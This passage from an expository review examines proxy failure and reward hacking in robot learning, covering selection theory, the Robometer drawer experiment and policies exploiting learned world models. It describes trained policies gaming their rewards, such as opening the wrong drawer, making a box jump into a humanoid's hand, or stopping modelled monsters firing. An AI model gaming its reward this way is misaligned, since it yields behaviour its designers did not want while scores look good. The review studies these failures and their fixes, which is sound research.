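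A much simpler method did almost as well. The experimenters froze the reward model after the period of random movement and trained the policy on its predictions alone, without comparing copies. On average, this matched the control in all three robot tasks and in two of four grid games. In one of the ten Ant runs, however, the policy exploited errors in the frozen model. The predicted return rose far above anything the robot could achieve, while its performance on the real task collapsed. This may be the experiment's most informative result, because nobody had deliberately introduced the fault. Ibarz and colleagues had seen the same pattern with frozen reward models in Atari games.

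Both methods depend on early data in which the fault does not appear. Opryshko and colleagues give the example of a boat-racing game in which an agent repeatedly collected boosts instead of following the course. A reward model would learn from the start that boosts are good, so the safeguard would not block the behaviour. In one of the grid games, stepping into a bucket makes every tomato plant look watered. The safeguard prevented the agent from exploiting this only when the experimenters gave it a model of the plants' true condition.

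Another common remedy penalises a policy for differing from one that the designers already trust. This limits optimisation pressure but has the same drawback as early stopping. For each of the four grid games, Opryshko and colleagues calculated whether any size of penalty would rank the policy trained on the true reward above both the trusted policy and the one that exploited the fault. In one game, no penalty size did so in any of ten runs. In another, a suitable size existed in 40 to 100 per cent of runs, depending on how they built the policies and measured the difference between them. Where no penalty worked, any penalty strong enough to rule out the exploit also ruled out the legitimate improvement. They did not train policies with the penalty, so these results show the best the method could achieve.

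### When a proxy holds up

Optimising a proxy does not always reduce the true reward. The true reward did not drop in about four fifths of the experiments on small random worlds, or for four of the nine proxies in the 2022 study when network size increased.

Some exploits are hard to find. Random movement does not reveal the button in Reacher, because the arm almost never holds still in the right place by chance. But an arm that performs its task correctly holds its tip on the target, which moves to a new position for every attempt. Eventually the target lies inside the hidden region, and the arm presses the button by performing its task. Opryshko and colleagues report that the ordinary learner consistently discovered the exploit when this happened. If training had ended earlier, the reward would have looked sound. Finding an exploit therefore depends on luck and persistence as well as the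 quality of the proxy, as it did in NetHack, where a stronger search exposed the loophole.

Pan and colleagues found no reward hacking with proxies that correlated closely with the true reward, and the geometry of the small worlds explains why a small angle between the two rewards is safer. But the correlation depends on which behaviour the designers use to measure it. During random movement, Reacher's faulty reward matches the true reward almost perfectly, and the 50-point difference appears only in behaviour that training produces later. A correlation measured on early policies would therefore miss the button's effect, whereas the angle would reflect it because the angle takes in all possible policies.

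The effect of selection also depends on how errors are distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, made precise the earlier point that rare, extreme errors can make selection harmful rather than just useless. As in regressional failure, a candidate's score is its true worth plus an error, which is independent of the true worth in most of their results. They keep only the candidates whose score exceeds a threshold and study how their true worth changes as the threshold rises.

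Suppose half the candidates are worth 1 and half are worth 0. The table gives the share of good candidates among those that pass, for three kinds of error. The normal error has a standard deviation of 1, the exponential error has a mean of 1, and the power-law error exceeds x with probability x^(−2.5) for any x above 1.

| Kind of error | Threshold 2 | Threshold 4 | Threshold 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
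| Normal | 87% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| Exponential | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Power-law | 85% | 67% | 57% |

To pass, a bad candidate needs an error one unit larger than a good candidate does. If errors are normally distributed, that extra unit becomes less likely as the threshold rises, so harder selection keeps helping. With exponential errors, the extra unit always reduces the chance of passing by the same factor, so harder selection makes no difference. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this the weak form of Goodhart's law. With power-law errors, an error of 10 is nearly as likely as an error of 9. At high thresholds, a candidate's worth hardly affects its chance of passing, and the candidates that pass are little better than a random draw. This is the strong form, in which the average worth of the candidates that pass first rises and then falls as the threshold increases.

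If the true reward also follows a power law, the outcome depends on whether the true reward or the proxy's error has the heavier tail. When extreme true rewards are sufficiently more common than extreme errors, the proxy becomes more reliable as selection becomes stricter.

Even a high correlation between measure and goal offers limited protection against over-selection. As a rough guide for power-law errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculate that at a correlation of 0.9, selecting more narrowly than the top 49 per cent can already be counterproductive. At 0.99, the limit is the top 14 per cent. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

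*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the earlier assumption that the error is independent of the goal. If both have light tails, optimising the measure remains benign. If the error has a heavy tail and depends on the goal, the paper gives a case in which the expected goal falls to 0, its lowest possible value. In that case the goal falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, which reverses the earlier finding that heavier tails are worse. A designer therefore needs to know how errors relate to the quality of the behaviour as well as how large they can get.

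The condition applies to robots only by analogy, because the model selects from a fixed pool of candidates, whereas training creates new policies. Still, Reacher fits the harmful pattern. Its true reward subtracts points for distance and effort, so it can never exceed zero, while the button adds a rare error of 50. A distance sensor that is never wrong by more than a centimetre would be much safer. None of the three experiments measured how errors were distributed across policies, so the theory may explain why their results differ, but the experiments don't test that explanation.

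### What the experimenters chose

All of these experiments took place in software, and the experimenters decided what could go wrong by writing flawed proxies, setting the odds for the random rewards, or hiding a button where the arm would eventually rest. On the narrow view of Goodhart's law, a competent engineer would not have included the button, and it is hardly surprising that learners exploit faults planted for them.

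That reply doesn't cover the random worlds, where an ordinary mismatch between proxy and true reward was enough to cause failure, or the Ant run that went wrong on a reward model nobody had tampered with. It does apply to the rates, so neither five proxies out of nine nor 19.3 per cent of random cases is an estimate of how often proxies fail in practice.

Real robots could do better or worse than these figures suggest. They usually get far fewer attempts than simulated ones, so they have less chance to find a rare exploit. But their cameras, joints and surroundings have faults that no experimenter listed beforehand, so the same comparison on a physical robot arm is stronger evidence.

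## A robot arm trained on a learned visual reward

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, compared training on a released reward model, in which nobody had planted a fault, with training on the true objective. They trained policies in simulation to open a drawer and then ran them on a physical robot arm. Training on the reward model's scores made the arm open the correct drawer more often, but also made it open the wrong one about three times as often. Policies trained on the true objective improved without this side effect.

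### How a network scores a robot from video

A visual reward model scores a robot's behaviour from camera images and a written instruction. In early 2026, two groups released general-purpose models of this kind. Both adapted a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text together.

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained a model to score a whole attempt from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). Most public recordings of robots show successes, so the researchers made failures from the same videos by cutting some short and pairing others with a different instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot, for example, became a failed attempt to clean the pot. Their larger model, RoboReward-8B, missed the human-verified score by 0.67 points on average, the smallest error of the 22 models they tested. On a real arm, training with its scores raised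 success at opening a drawer from 10 to 80 per cent, compared with 90 per cent when a person gave the rewards.

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained the network in *Robometer* on more than a million recordings, including many failures. It is hard to say how much progress a failed attempt has made at each moment, so they also trained the network to pick the better of two recordings. Christiano and colleagues had asked people to make these comparisons, but Liang and colleagues generated them automatically, for instance by pairing a success with a failure. Some pairs included a recording of a robot doing a different task from the one in the instruction, and the network learned to assign that recording zero progress.

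In a test on a real arm, training with Robometer's rewards raised the success rate from 20 to 85 per cent, while training with RoboReward's reached only 55 per cent. Liang and colleagues explain that RoboReward often gave its maximum score for the wrong task, such as picking up the wrong object, which reinforced the mistake. Luo and colleagues found the same fault in Robometer.

### The drawer experiment

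In the main experiment, a simulated arm receives the instruction "open the middle drawer". The upper drawer is already partly open. An attempt succeeds if the middle drawer ends at least 54 millimetres open. Luo and colleagues call a failed attempt a wrong-object failure if the arm has opened the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further. They determine these outcomes from the simulator's record of the drawers' positions. Robometer receives only eight video frames and the instruction. The reward is its estimate, at the last frame, of the probability that the task succeeded.

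The arm used a diffusion policy, a network that starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into a short sequence of movements. The policy had learned from demonstrations before the experiment began. In each training run, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it over 5,040 attempts. For the ground-truth control, Luo and colleagues used the same starting policy, algorithm and number of attempts, but based the reward on how far the middle drawer had actually opened, up to 54 millimetres.

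They tested every policy on 512 further attempts. The starting policy succeeded in 17.2 per cent of them and had wrong-object failures in 14.1 per cent. The table gives the changes after training, in percentage points.

| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True opening of the middle drawer (control) | +13.9 | +1.6 |

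All five training runs with Robometer raised both figures, while the control's small rise in wrong-object failures was within the margin of error. Luo and colleagues then added three more runs per reward. Across all eight runs per reward, the rate of wrong-object failures was 8.3 points higher with Robometer than with the control (95 per cent interval 5.0 to 11.6). Both sets of policies had moved about equally far from the starting policy, so weaker optimisation pressure does not explain the control's better result.

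Liang and colleagues recommend a somewhat different procedure, which adds a reward for progress and ends an attempt once Robometer's estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. This procedure raised wrong-object failures by 11.1 points. In a related set of drawer attempts, Robometer's estimate exceeded 0.6 in 89 per cent of wrong-object failures but only 73 per cent of successes.

This is a proxy failure in which the proxy and an unwanted outcome rise together. The average Robometer score rose with training, and the control shows that training on the true objective would not have produced the extra openings of the wrong drawer. No person took part in the scoring, and the reward model stayed fixed, so nothing adapted to the policy.

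### The same policies on a physical arm

Luo and colleagues next ran the policies on a Franka Research 3, a common research arm, in front of a full-scale copy of the simulated cabinet. They gave the starting policy 120 trials, and the three policies trained on Robometer and three from the control 40 each. They mixed the conditions in random order.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
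| Starting policy | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on true opening (control) | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The 14.2-point gap in wrong-object failures has a wide interval, from 4.2 to 25.0, but Luo and colleagues had chosen this comparison before the first trial. Each of the three Robometer policies opened the wrong drawer more often than any control policy. An earlier test with a different starting policy and 40 trials per condition found a gap in the same direction, but was too small to be conclusive.

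None of the policies was trained on the physical arm. The trials therefore show that a habit learned in simulation persists on real hardware, which rules out an exploit that works only in the simulator's physics. They do not show what would happen if the reward were computed from real camera images during training. Robometer's scores for videos of the starting policy on the arm suggest that the result would be similar, since wrong-object failures averaged 0.59 and successes only 0.34. The average across all trials was 0.10.

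### Why the reward model looked accurate

Before training on a reward model, engineers usually check whether it separates successes from failures. A common measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. Robometer scored 0.850 on the starting policy's attempts. But when Luo and colleagues compared successes only with failures involving the wrong object, the AUROC was 0.539, barely better than chance.

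The overall figure hides this weakness because wrong-object failures were a small share of all failures. Of the 424 failed attempts, 72 were wrong-object failures. In most of the other 352, the arm made little progress, and Robometer gave them low scores, with an AUROC of 0.914 against successes. The overall figure is the weighted average of the two:

(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 = 0.850.

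Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, the overall AUROC would still have been 0.76.

To find out what Robometer had missed, Luo and colleagues scored the same video frames under different instructions. The scores fell almost to zero with "pick up the cup", so the model could distinguish between types of task. But with "open the top drawer", the score for attempts that had opened the middle drawer rose from 0.68 to 0.75, and was still higher than the score for attempts that had opened the top one. RoboReward-8B made the same mistake by a small margin. Both models' scores depended mainly on whether a drawer had opened, and little on which drawer the instruction named.

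Lee and colleagues had encouraged using accuracy as a guide. In simulated tasks, they found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy on recorded attempts and the success of policies trained on it. But training changes how often each kind of attempt occurs, and accuracy is measured on attempts recorded before that change. Luo and colleagues cite Fluri and colleagues (2025), whose *The perils of optimizing learned reward functions* gives a general result that low prediction error need not mean low regret after optimisation. Regret is the amount of true reward a policy loses compared with the best policy available. Suppose a reward model is correct about 99 of every 100 recorded attempts and badly overrates the other one. Its average error is small, but a policy trained to maximise its score may repeat the overrated behaviour almost every time.

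### Which outcomes training makes more common

Luo and colleagues explain their result with a formula from reinforcement learning. Suppose that training maximises

average reward − β × (distance from the starting policy),

where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A large β keeps the policy close to where it started, so 1/β measures the strength of the optimisation. The best solution multiplies the starting probability of each possible attempt by e^(r/β), where r is the attempt's reward, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

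Under weak optimisation, r/β is small and e^(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. Let p₀ be an outcome's share of attempts before training. Averaging the multiplier over attempts with that outcome, and dividing by its average over all attempts, gives the share after training:

p ≈ p₀ × [1 + (mean reward of the outcome − mean reward of all attempts) / β].

An outcome therefore becomes more common if its mean reward is above the average for all attempts, even if it scores lower than success. On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer's mean score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 overall, which implies about 0.18 for the other failures. The last column of the table gives the formula's results with 1/β = 0.5.

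| Outcome | Share before | Mean score | Difference from overall mean | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | +0.32 | 19.9% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.61 | +0.29 | 16.1% |
| Other failure | 68.8% | 0.18 | −0.14 | 64.0% |

Most attempts that accomplish nothing score far below 0.61, so opening either drawer improves the Robometer score. Training turns some of these attempts into successes and others into wrong-object failures.

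The formula only approximates a full training run, which can also create movements that the starting policy never made. Luo and colleagues used the exact multiplier instead of the approximation, and chose the value of β that would raise the average score by as much as training did. For Robometer, this method predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2 points. The measured increases over eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2 points, so the method predicted the direction of both changes correctly but underestimated the rise in wrong-object failures.

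The rule also implies that the effect should weaken as a policy improves, because the average score rises. If 90 per cent of attempts succeeded and the rest were split equally between the two kinds of failure, the average would be about 0.62, assuming the same mean score for each outcome. Wrong-object failures, at 0.61, would then become slightly less common with further training. The effect is much stronger for a robot that starts with a success rate of 17 per cent.

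### Predictions made before training

Luo and colleagues made the drawer prediction for Robometer after seeing the results, so it only weakly supports the rule. They therefore made predictions for a second simulated task before training on it. The arm had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube lay nearby. The starting policy chose a cube mainly by its position, so stacking the decoy mostly took the place of stacking the correct cube. For this task, the rule therefore predicts that wrong-object failures will become more common only if their mean score is higher than the mean for successes, rather than the mean for all attempts.

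Luo and colleagues tested three arrangements. In the first, the target lay in the position that Robometer scored lower, and a decoy of nearly the same red lay in the other. Robometer's scores averaged 0.67 for stacks of the decoy and 0.55 for stacks of the target, so the rule predicted more wrong-object failures. Training on Robometer raised these failures from 20 to 69 per cent, while a control trained on true success eliminated them. The second arrangement swapped the two cubes. The third kept the original positions but sometimes used a blue decoy, which Robometer could distinguish from the target much better. The rule predicted no increase in either case, and wrong-object failures fell from 18 per cent to zero in both.

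These predictions are impressive, especially for the first two arrangements, which differ only in which cube lies where. But they depend on knowing what an outcome competes with. In the second arrangement, stacks of the decoy scored about 0.52, well above the average of 0.34 for all attempts. An engineer using the drawer version of the rule would have wrongly predicted that these stacks would increase.

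The rule can serve as a safety check before training. Researchers run the starting policy a few hundred times, label the outcomes, and see whether any unwanted outcome scores higher than the outcomes it competes with. The check was correct in all nine of Luo and colleagues' studies that fine-tuned the whole movement-generating network, and they made seven of those predictions before training. It works only for failures that someone has thought to label, so it would not have found radio reception in Layzell's circuits unless someone already suspected it.

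### Whether rising success makes this a weaker form of Goodhart's law

In the drawer experiment, the success rate never began to fall, unlike the true reward in some of Karwowski and colleagues' simulated worlds. The Goodhart effect was milder even than the weak form that El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe, in which stronger selection stops helping. A plot of only Robometer's score and the success rate would have shown both increasing.

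Whether the robot became more useful depends on how much harm opening the wrong drawer does. Suppose each success adds 1 and each wrong-object failure subtracts c. In simulation, training on Robometer changed the value of 100 attempts by 10.2 − 10.9c, which is negative if c is above about 0.94. On the physical arm, the change was 6.7 − 15.8c, which is negative if c is above about 0.42. Opening the wrong drawer is a minor nuisance when the robot is fetching a pen, but in a medicine cabinet the harm could easily outweigh the value of a success, and training would then have lowered the true objective.

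Gentler optimisation does not solve the problem. Luo and colleagues followed training from a second starting policy, which already had some training on learned rewards. A quarter of the way through, success had risen by 1.1 points and wrong-object failures by 0.7. The increases were 3.1 and 2.0 points halfway through, and 8.4 and 3.8 by the end. Stopping early would have reduced the harm but given up most of the improvement.

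Success fell in other experiments. Luo and colleagues froze the policy's network and trained only a selector that chose the policy's starting point from 24 fixed sets of random numbers. This made the optimisation much stronger, because the selector could settle on whichever sets scored highest. In one run on the drawer task, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. The same selector trained on the true objective reached 54 successes. A second run with the same algorithm gave almost the same result. In three further runs with another algorithm, successes fell from 4 to 3, 11 to 2 and 6 to 2 out of 32. The changes in two of the five runs, including the drop from 4 to 3, were within the margin of error.

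Under strong optimisation, the multiplier e^(r/β) gives far more weight to the very highest scores than to average ones. With β = 0.02, an attempt that scores 0.95 gets about 12 times the multiplier of one that scores 0.90. Wrong-object failures were unusually common at the top of Robometer's range. Among nearly 21,000 drawer attempts by the second starting policy and policies trained from it, 13 of the 16 highest-scoring attempts opened the wrong drawer.

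The mild and severe results therefore come from the same flaw under different amounts of optimisation pressure. In Manheim and Garrabrant's classification, the mild result resembles regressional failure, because selecting by score favours attempts that Robometer overrates as well as good ones. But these errors are systematic, so scoring the same video again would not average them out. The severe result is closer to extremal failure.

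Flawed reward models did not always lead to proxy failure. Wrong-object failures clearly increased in 11 of the 29 settings with a frozen network, which also included the stacking task and an older reward model called LIV. Luo and colleagues also chose scenes that were likely to cause confusion, with a drawer already ajar or a decoy almost the same colour as the target. The results show that ordinary released reward models can cause this failure, but do not estimate how often it happens in robots at work.

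### Changing what the reward model sees

Luo and colleagues' fix changes the images Robometer receives and leaves Robometer itself unchanged. After each simulated attempt, a program returns every object not named in the instruction to its original place, re-renders the eight frames and has Robometer score them. If the arm has opened only the upper drawer, the new frames show the drawer as it was at the start, so the attempt appears to have accomplished nothing.

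Redrawing the frames with the objects moved back lowered the mean score of wrong-object failures in the starting policy's attempts from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. Successes still averaged 0.61. Policies trained on these scores gained 14.1 points in success and only 1.9 in wrong-object failures, almost the same as the control. In the stacking arrangement where wrong-object failures had reached 69 per cent, they disappeared, and success rose from 19 to 82 per cent. On the physical arm, the drawer policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8 per cent of trials and succeeded in 18.3 per cent. Redrawing the frames without moving the objects back did not help, so the reset was responsible.

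Luo and colleagues tried a cruder repair that gave no reward whenever an unnamed object had moved by more than a millimetre. But 85 of the starting policy's 88 successful attempts had also nudged another drawer, so the rule took away the reward for those attempts too. Successes fell from 88 to 25 out of 512 attempts.

The repair supports the narrow view that engineers can usually correct a bad measure once they know what is wrong with it. However, both research groups had anticipated that a robot might do the wrong task. They had trained their models on videos with mismatched instructions, but many such examples can be recognised from the type of action alone. Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples in which the robot performs the right action on the wrong object. Their repair also needs a simulator that can move objects back, so it cannot be used when a robot learns directly on hardware.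 It covers only failures that involve moving something the instruction does not name.

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Dream2Reward*, score the robot's movement instead of the apparent state of the task. They trained a network on successful demonstrations to predict how the scene should change over the next half second. The scene is represented by a long list of numbers that another network computes from the image, so both the predicted and the actual change have a direction and a size. The main part of the reward is

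cos(angle between the two changes) × e^(−|log(ratio of their sizes)|).

A movement that matches the prediction scores 1. A movement in the right direction but half the expected size scores 0.5, and one in the opposite direction scores below zero. A further penalty applies when the size is wrong. An arm that stalls close to its goal therefore loses reward, even though it might look nearly finished in a picture of the scene.

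Zhang and colleagues compared Dream2Reward with Robo-Dopamine, another model that estimates progress, in a simulated task where an arm had to close a microwave. They put both rewards on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured the gap between average reward and true success late in training. The gap was 0.001 for Dream2Reward and 0.222 for Robo-Dopamine. The policies trained with Robo-Dopamine received substantial reward without learning the task.

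The same experiment did not include a policy trained on Robometer. On recordings of real robots, Dream2Reward separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.95, against 0.93 for Robometer, but a model can have a high overall AUROC and still be unable to tell one drawer from another. Dream2Reward does use the instruction, and its AUROC fell to 0.80 without it. It is still unknown whether Dream2Reward would give a low score to an arm that smoothly opened the wrong drawer.

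## Robots trained inside learned models of the world

In the drawer experiment, a trained network supplied the reward, but a conventional physics simulator determined how the drawers moved. Some robot researchers now also replace the simulator with a world model, a network that predicts what a robot will observe after each action. A policy can then practise on these predictions.

Training on a real robot is slow. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid's policy for 4 million steps, which would take 111 hours of continuous movement at the robot's rate of ten steps per second. A standard algorithm they tried for comparison used 25 million steps, or about 29 days. A physics simulator avoids this delay, but people have to model every object in it, and Amigo and colleagues mention gravel, T-shirts and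 the pull-tab of a drinks can as hard cases. A world model instead learns from recordings of the real robot.

A rollout is a stretch of predicted behaviour that starts from one or more recorded frames. The policy chooses an action, the model predicts what the camera will show next, and the process repeats from that prediction. A reward model scores the predicted frames. The proxy is therefore the reward earned in rollouts, and the true objective is success on the real robot. A robot can also use a world model just to plan its next move, but the survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that training carries the model's prediction errors into the policy itself.

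### How training finds a model's errors

Each prediction in a rollout builds on earlier predictions, so small errors add up. Suppose a world model misplaces a box by 1 millimetre at every step, and any error already present grows by 5 per cent per step. The error after t steps is

e_t = 1.05 × e_(t−1) + 1, with e₀ = 0.

| Steps | 1 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in millimetres | 1 | 10 | 24 | 75 | 434 |

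At ten steps per second, a model that is accurate to a millimetre over one step misplaces the box by more than 40 centimetres after 6.4 seconds.

Errors of this kind might hinder a policy as often as they help it, but training favours the ones that help. Suppose an ordinary grasp succeeds in 30 per cent of rollouts, while after an odd twist of the wrist the model shows the box in the hand 90 per cent of the time. If the twist occurs in one of every 1,000 recorded attempts, the error would barely affect a test on the recordings, just as Robometer's overall accuracy hid its confusion between drawers. But the twist earns three times as much reward as a grasp, so training makes it more common, even though it leaves the real robot's hand empty. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), another survey, therefore recommends testing a world model by optimising a policy against it as well as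 by checking its predictions.

In an early case, *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent to dodge fireballs inside a learned model of a scene from the video game Doom. The agent found a way of moving that stopped the modelled monsters from ever firing. It survived easily in the model but did badly in the actual game, where the monsters still fired. Ha and Schmidhuber then made the model's predictions more random, so that the agent could rely less on any particular error in the model.

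### A box that jumped into a humanoid's hand

Amigo and colleagues found similar exploits with a Unitree G1 humanoid robot, which had to grasp a box by its soft handle and lift it off a table. They recorded 16.5 hours of free play, in which the robot moved and handled objects without a fixed task, and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter world model on the recordings. A person labelled frames that showed the task, and a network trained on these labels rewarded predicted frames that looked like part of a demonstration. The policy started from scratch with no demonstrations to imitate, so nothing kept it close to the recorded movements.

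In one exploit, the hand moved into a lifting pose without touching the box, and the box jumped into its grasp. In another, the hand stayed at a distance and the box moved towards it, as if pulled by an "invisible force".

Amigo and colleagues do not explain why the model made these errors. A plausible reason is that in recordings of successful lifts, a hand in the lifting pose is holding the box. A network that has learned this association may add the box to the picture when the policy produces the pose with an empty hand. That would be causal failure in Manheim and Garrabrant's classification, because the policy produces the pose that accompanies a successful lift without lifting the box.

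To correct the model, the researchers ran the exploiting policies on the real G1 and recorded the results. They did this in seven rounds of between about 11 minutes and an hour of recordings each. The total was 4.4 hours, about a fifth of the final 20.9 hours of data. After each round, they started from the model trained on free play, trained it further on all the recordings so far, and fitted a new reward network. They also looked for errors by exploring the model through a virtual-reality headset, and collected more data where its predictions were poor.

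The final policy lifted the box in 8 of 10 attempts on the real robot. A policy trained to imitate 231 demonstrations succeeded in 7, and a difference of one attempt means little. The policy trained with PPO, the standard algorithm, for 25 million steps in the same world model succeeded once.

The evidence that patching helped is much weaker. Amigo and colleagues show pictures of rollouts in which the box no longer jumps or slides after patching, but they give no success rate for a policy trained in the unpatched model. They had no comparison model trained on another 4.4 hours of free play. The seven rounds may have been essential, or the extra data may have helped mainly because it showed the robot near the box. They also don't say whether the seventh round removed the last exploit.

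Another of their experiments shows that a policy can exploit a world model's reward without relying on impossible physics. A four-legged robot had to push a cube into a football goal. Frames that showed progress earned 1 point, and frames with the cube in the goal earned 10. In 64-step rollouts, PPO learned to approach the cube and back away again to collect single points. In 128-step rollouts, it learned to push the cube into the goal, but it succeeded in only 40 per cent of real-world attempts.

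### Imagined successes and one refresh of the model

Many robot policies now start from a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) improved such policies inside a world model adapted from a video generator. The paper calls a systematic mismatch between predicted and real outcomes a hallucination. In its example, the world model predicts a successful grasp, but the same movement fails in reality. Training on the predicted success would reinforce the failed movement.

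Their world model became less accurate over longer rollouts. They measured the visual difference between predicted and actual frames with LPIPS, a score that is zero for identical images. The score rose from 0.047 over 128 frames to 0.063 over 256 and 0.091 over 512.

Jiang and colleagues limited the damage in two ways. They started some rollouts from recorded frames just before the point where the original policy usually failed, so the model had to predict only the decisive moments, such as the contact between gripper and object. They also retrained the model once. They first trained it on 1,500 recorded attempts by the original policy and optimised the policy inside it. They then recorded 1,000 attempts by the changed policy, retrained the model with the new recordings, and continued to optimise the policy.

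They tested the method on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tasks, where the world model imitates a conventional simulator. The simulator also provides an independent measure of success. The table gives average success rates for two sets of starting policies, one trained on a single demonstration per task and the other on all available demonstrations. Each training method used 2,500 attempts in LIBERO per group of ten tasks. WMPO is an earlier method that trains policies in a world model.

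| Method | Start from one demonstration per task | Start from all demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 40.5% | 88.1% |
| Training directly in LIBERO | 44.6% | 89.7% |
| WMPO | 50.9% | 92.4% |
| WoVR | 69.5% | 96.0% |

The gains carried over to physical robots. Average success rose from 51.1 to 80.0 per cent across three tasks on a Franka arm, and from 15.5 to 28.9 per cent across three other tasks on a less precise arm. Each percentage is based on 90 attempts.

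To isolate the effect of the refresh, Jiang and colleagues gave another world model the same number of recordings, all from the original policy. They compared the results on two of the four LIBERO task groups, where the starting policy succeeded in 50.0 per cent of attempts.

| Recordings used for the world model | Success after training |
|---|---|
| 1,500 of the original policy | 75.8% |
| 2,500 of the original policy | 77.5% |
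| 1,500 of the original policy and 1,000 of the changed policy | 82.5% |

Adding a thousand recordings of the original policy raised success by 1.7 points, while adding a thousand of the changed policy raised it by 6.7. This is good evidence that the source of the data matters as well as its quantity. It fits the idea that training had moved the policy into situations where the model was wrong. But the changed policy also succeeded more often, so the model probably learned more from its recordings about what success looks like. The comparison can't separate these explanations. Even without added recordings, training in the world model raised success by more than 25 points, so the model's errors did not outweigh the benefit of training in it.

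### Shorter rollouts and a penalty for doubtful predictions

*WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to robots with several cameras and to longer tasks. One task, packing a phone in a box, took about 70 seconds and had four stages, ending with closing the lid. When the world model generated the whole task from the beginning, it overestimated how often the policy completed the later stages. Its estimates were closer to the real completion rates when each stage began from recorded frames.

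The researchers therefore trained the policy on short rollouts, each covering one stage. They tested the resulting policies on the complete task, with 20 attempts on a real robot for each kind of training.

| Training in the world model | Successes out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 6 |
| Whole task, one reward at the end | 10 |
| Whole task, a reward for each stage | 11 |
| Single stages, each equally often | 15 |
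| Single stages, each as often as whole-task rollouts reached it | 4 |

The improvement cannot come entirely from shorter rollouts, because the worst policy also trained on them. That policy started training at the final stage less often, and it closed the lid in only 4 of the 18 attempts that reached that stage. A policy that practised every stage equally closed it in 15 of 16. How researchers distribute practice can therefore matter as much as the accuracy of the predictions. In a separate test on six real tasks, training in the world model raised average success from 39.2 to 55.8 per cent.

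Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, left the rollouts as they were and reduced the reward for doubtful ones. They trained a second network to estimate how far each predicted clip of eight frames would differ from reality. If R is the original reward and H the estimated degree of hallucination, from 0 to 1, the new reward is

(1 − αH) × R.

A clip with a reward of 1 and an H of 0.5 earns 0.85 when α = 0.3 and 0.5 when α = 1.

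People judged 18 of 50 test clips to contain hallucinations. The network ranked a hallucinated clip above a sound one 94 per cent of the time. A standard measure of image quality did so only 31 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing, so a sharp, convincing picture does not indicate a correct prediction.

The penalty had mixed effects. Chen and colleagues compared it with their own version of WoVR, which left out the refresh. Across three groups of LIBERO tasks, the penalty raised average success from 60.9 to 63.7 per cent, but it lowered success on one group from 64.0 to 61.6 per cent. A stronger penalty raised that group's result to 66.2 per cent. On two tasks with a real G1, the policy with the penalty succeeded in 32 of 40 attempts, compared with 29 without it and 27 for the starting policy. Differences that small could easily be due to chance.

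The penalty also adds another learned measure to the proxy, so a policy could in principle score higher by finding wrong predictions that the second network rates as reliable. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the quantity they trained that network to estimate does not guarantee physically valid predictions.

### Proxy failure or ordinary prediction error

A sceptic might say that these cases show only that the models were inaccurate. Every simulator has errors, and a policy trained in a poor one will do worse on the robot than in simulation. For example, Amigo and colleagues also trained policies in a smaller, less accurate world model, and those policies failed in all 30 real attempts across three tasks. The model's poor predictions could explain that result even if the policies did not exploit its errors.

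Proxy failure differs from ordinary prediction error in that optimisation makes the error larger than it was on the original recordings. Suppose a model predicts a success rate of 40 per cent for the starting policy, and the robot achieves 38. After training, the model predicts 90 per cent and the robot achieves 55. The robot has improved, but the overestimate has grown from 2 to 35 percentage points. This would be proxy failure, because the additional false successes are unwanted and training on the real robot would not have produced them. If the overestimate had stayed near 2 points, it would be ordinary prediction error.

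Exploitation should produce mainly errors that raise the reward, so the direction of the error matters as well as its size. Errors can also grow without exploitation, because any new behaviour takes a policy into situations that the recordings cover less well, where predictions tend to be worse. The G1's policy got its reward because the model predicted the box's motion incorrectly, whereas Doyle's LQG controller did not benefit from an error in the plant's gain.

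The training curves in *WoVR* are the most direct evidence. Before the refresh, success in the world model could keep rising while success in LIBERO lagged behind, and afterward the two agreed more closely. The exploits on the G1 are further evidence, since training selected for movements that triggered impossible events. But Amigo and colleagues do not report how often the model made the same errors on the original recordings.

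Zhou and colleagues compared a world model's predictions with real outcomes when a policy varied its actions at random, as it does during training. For the main camera, the average prediction error (LPIPS) was 0.206, compared with 0.148 on recorded demonstrations. The two test sets may not be equally difficult, however, because two older world models had lower errors on the policy's actions than on the demonstrations. The actions also came from random exploration, and the test did not measure how the error changed as optimisation progressed.

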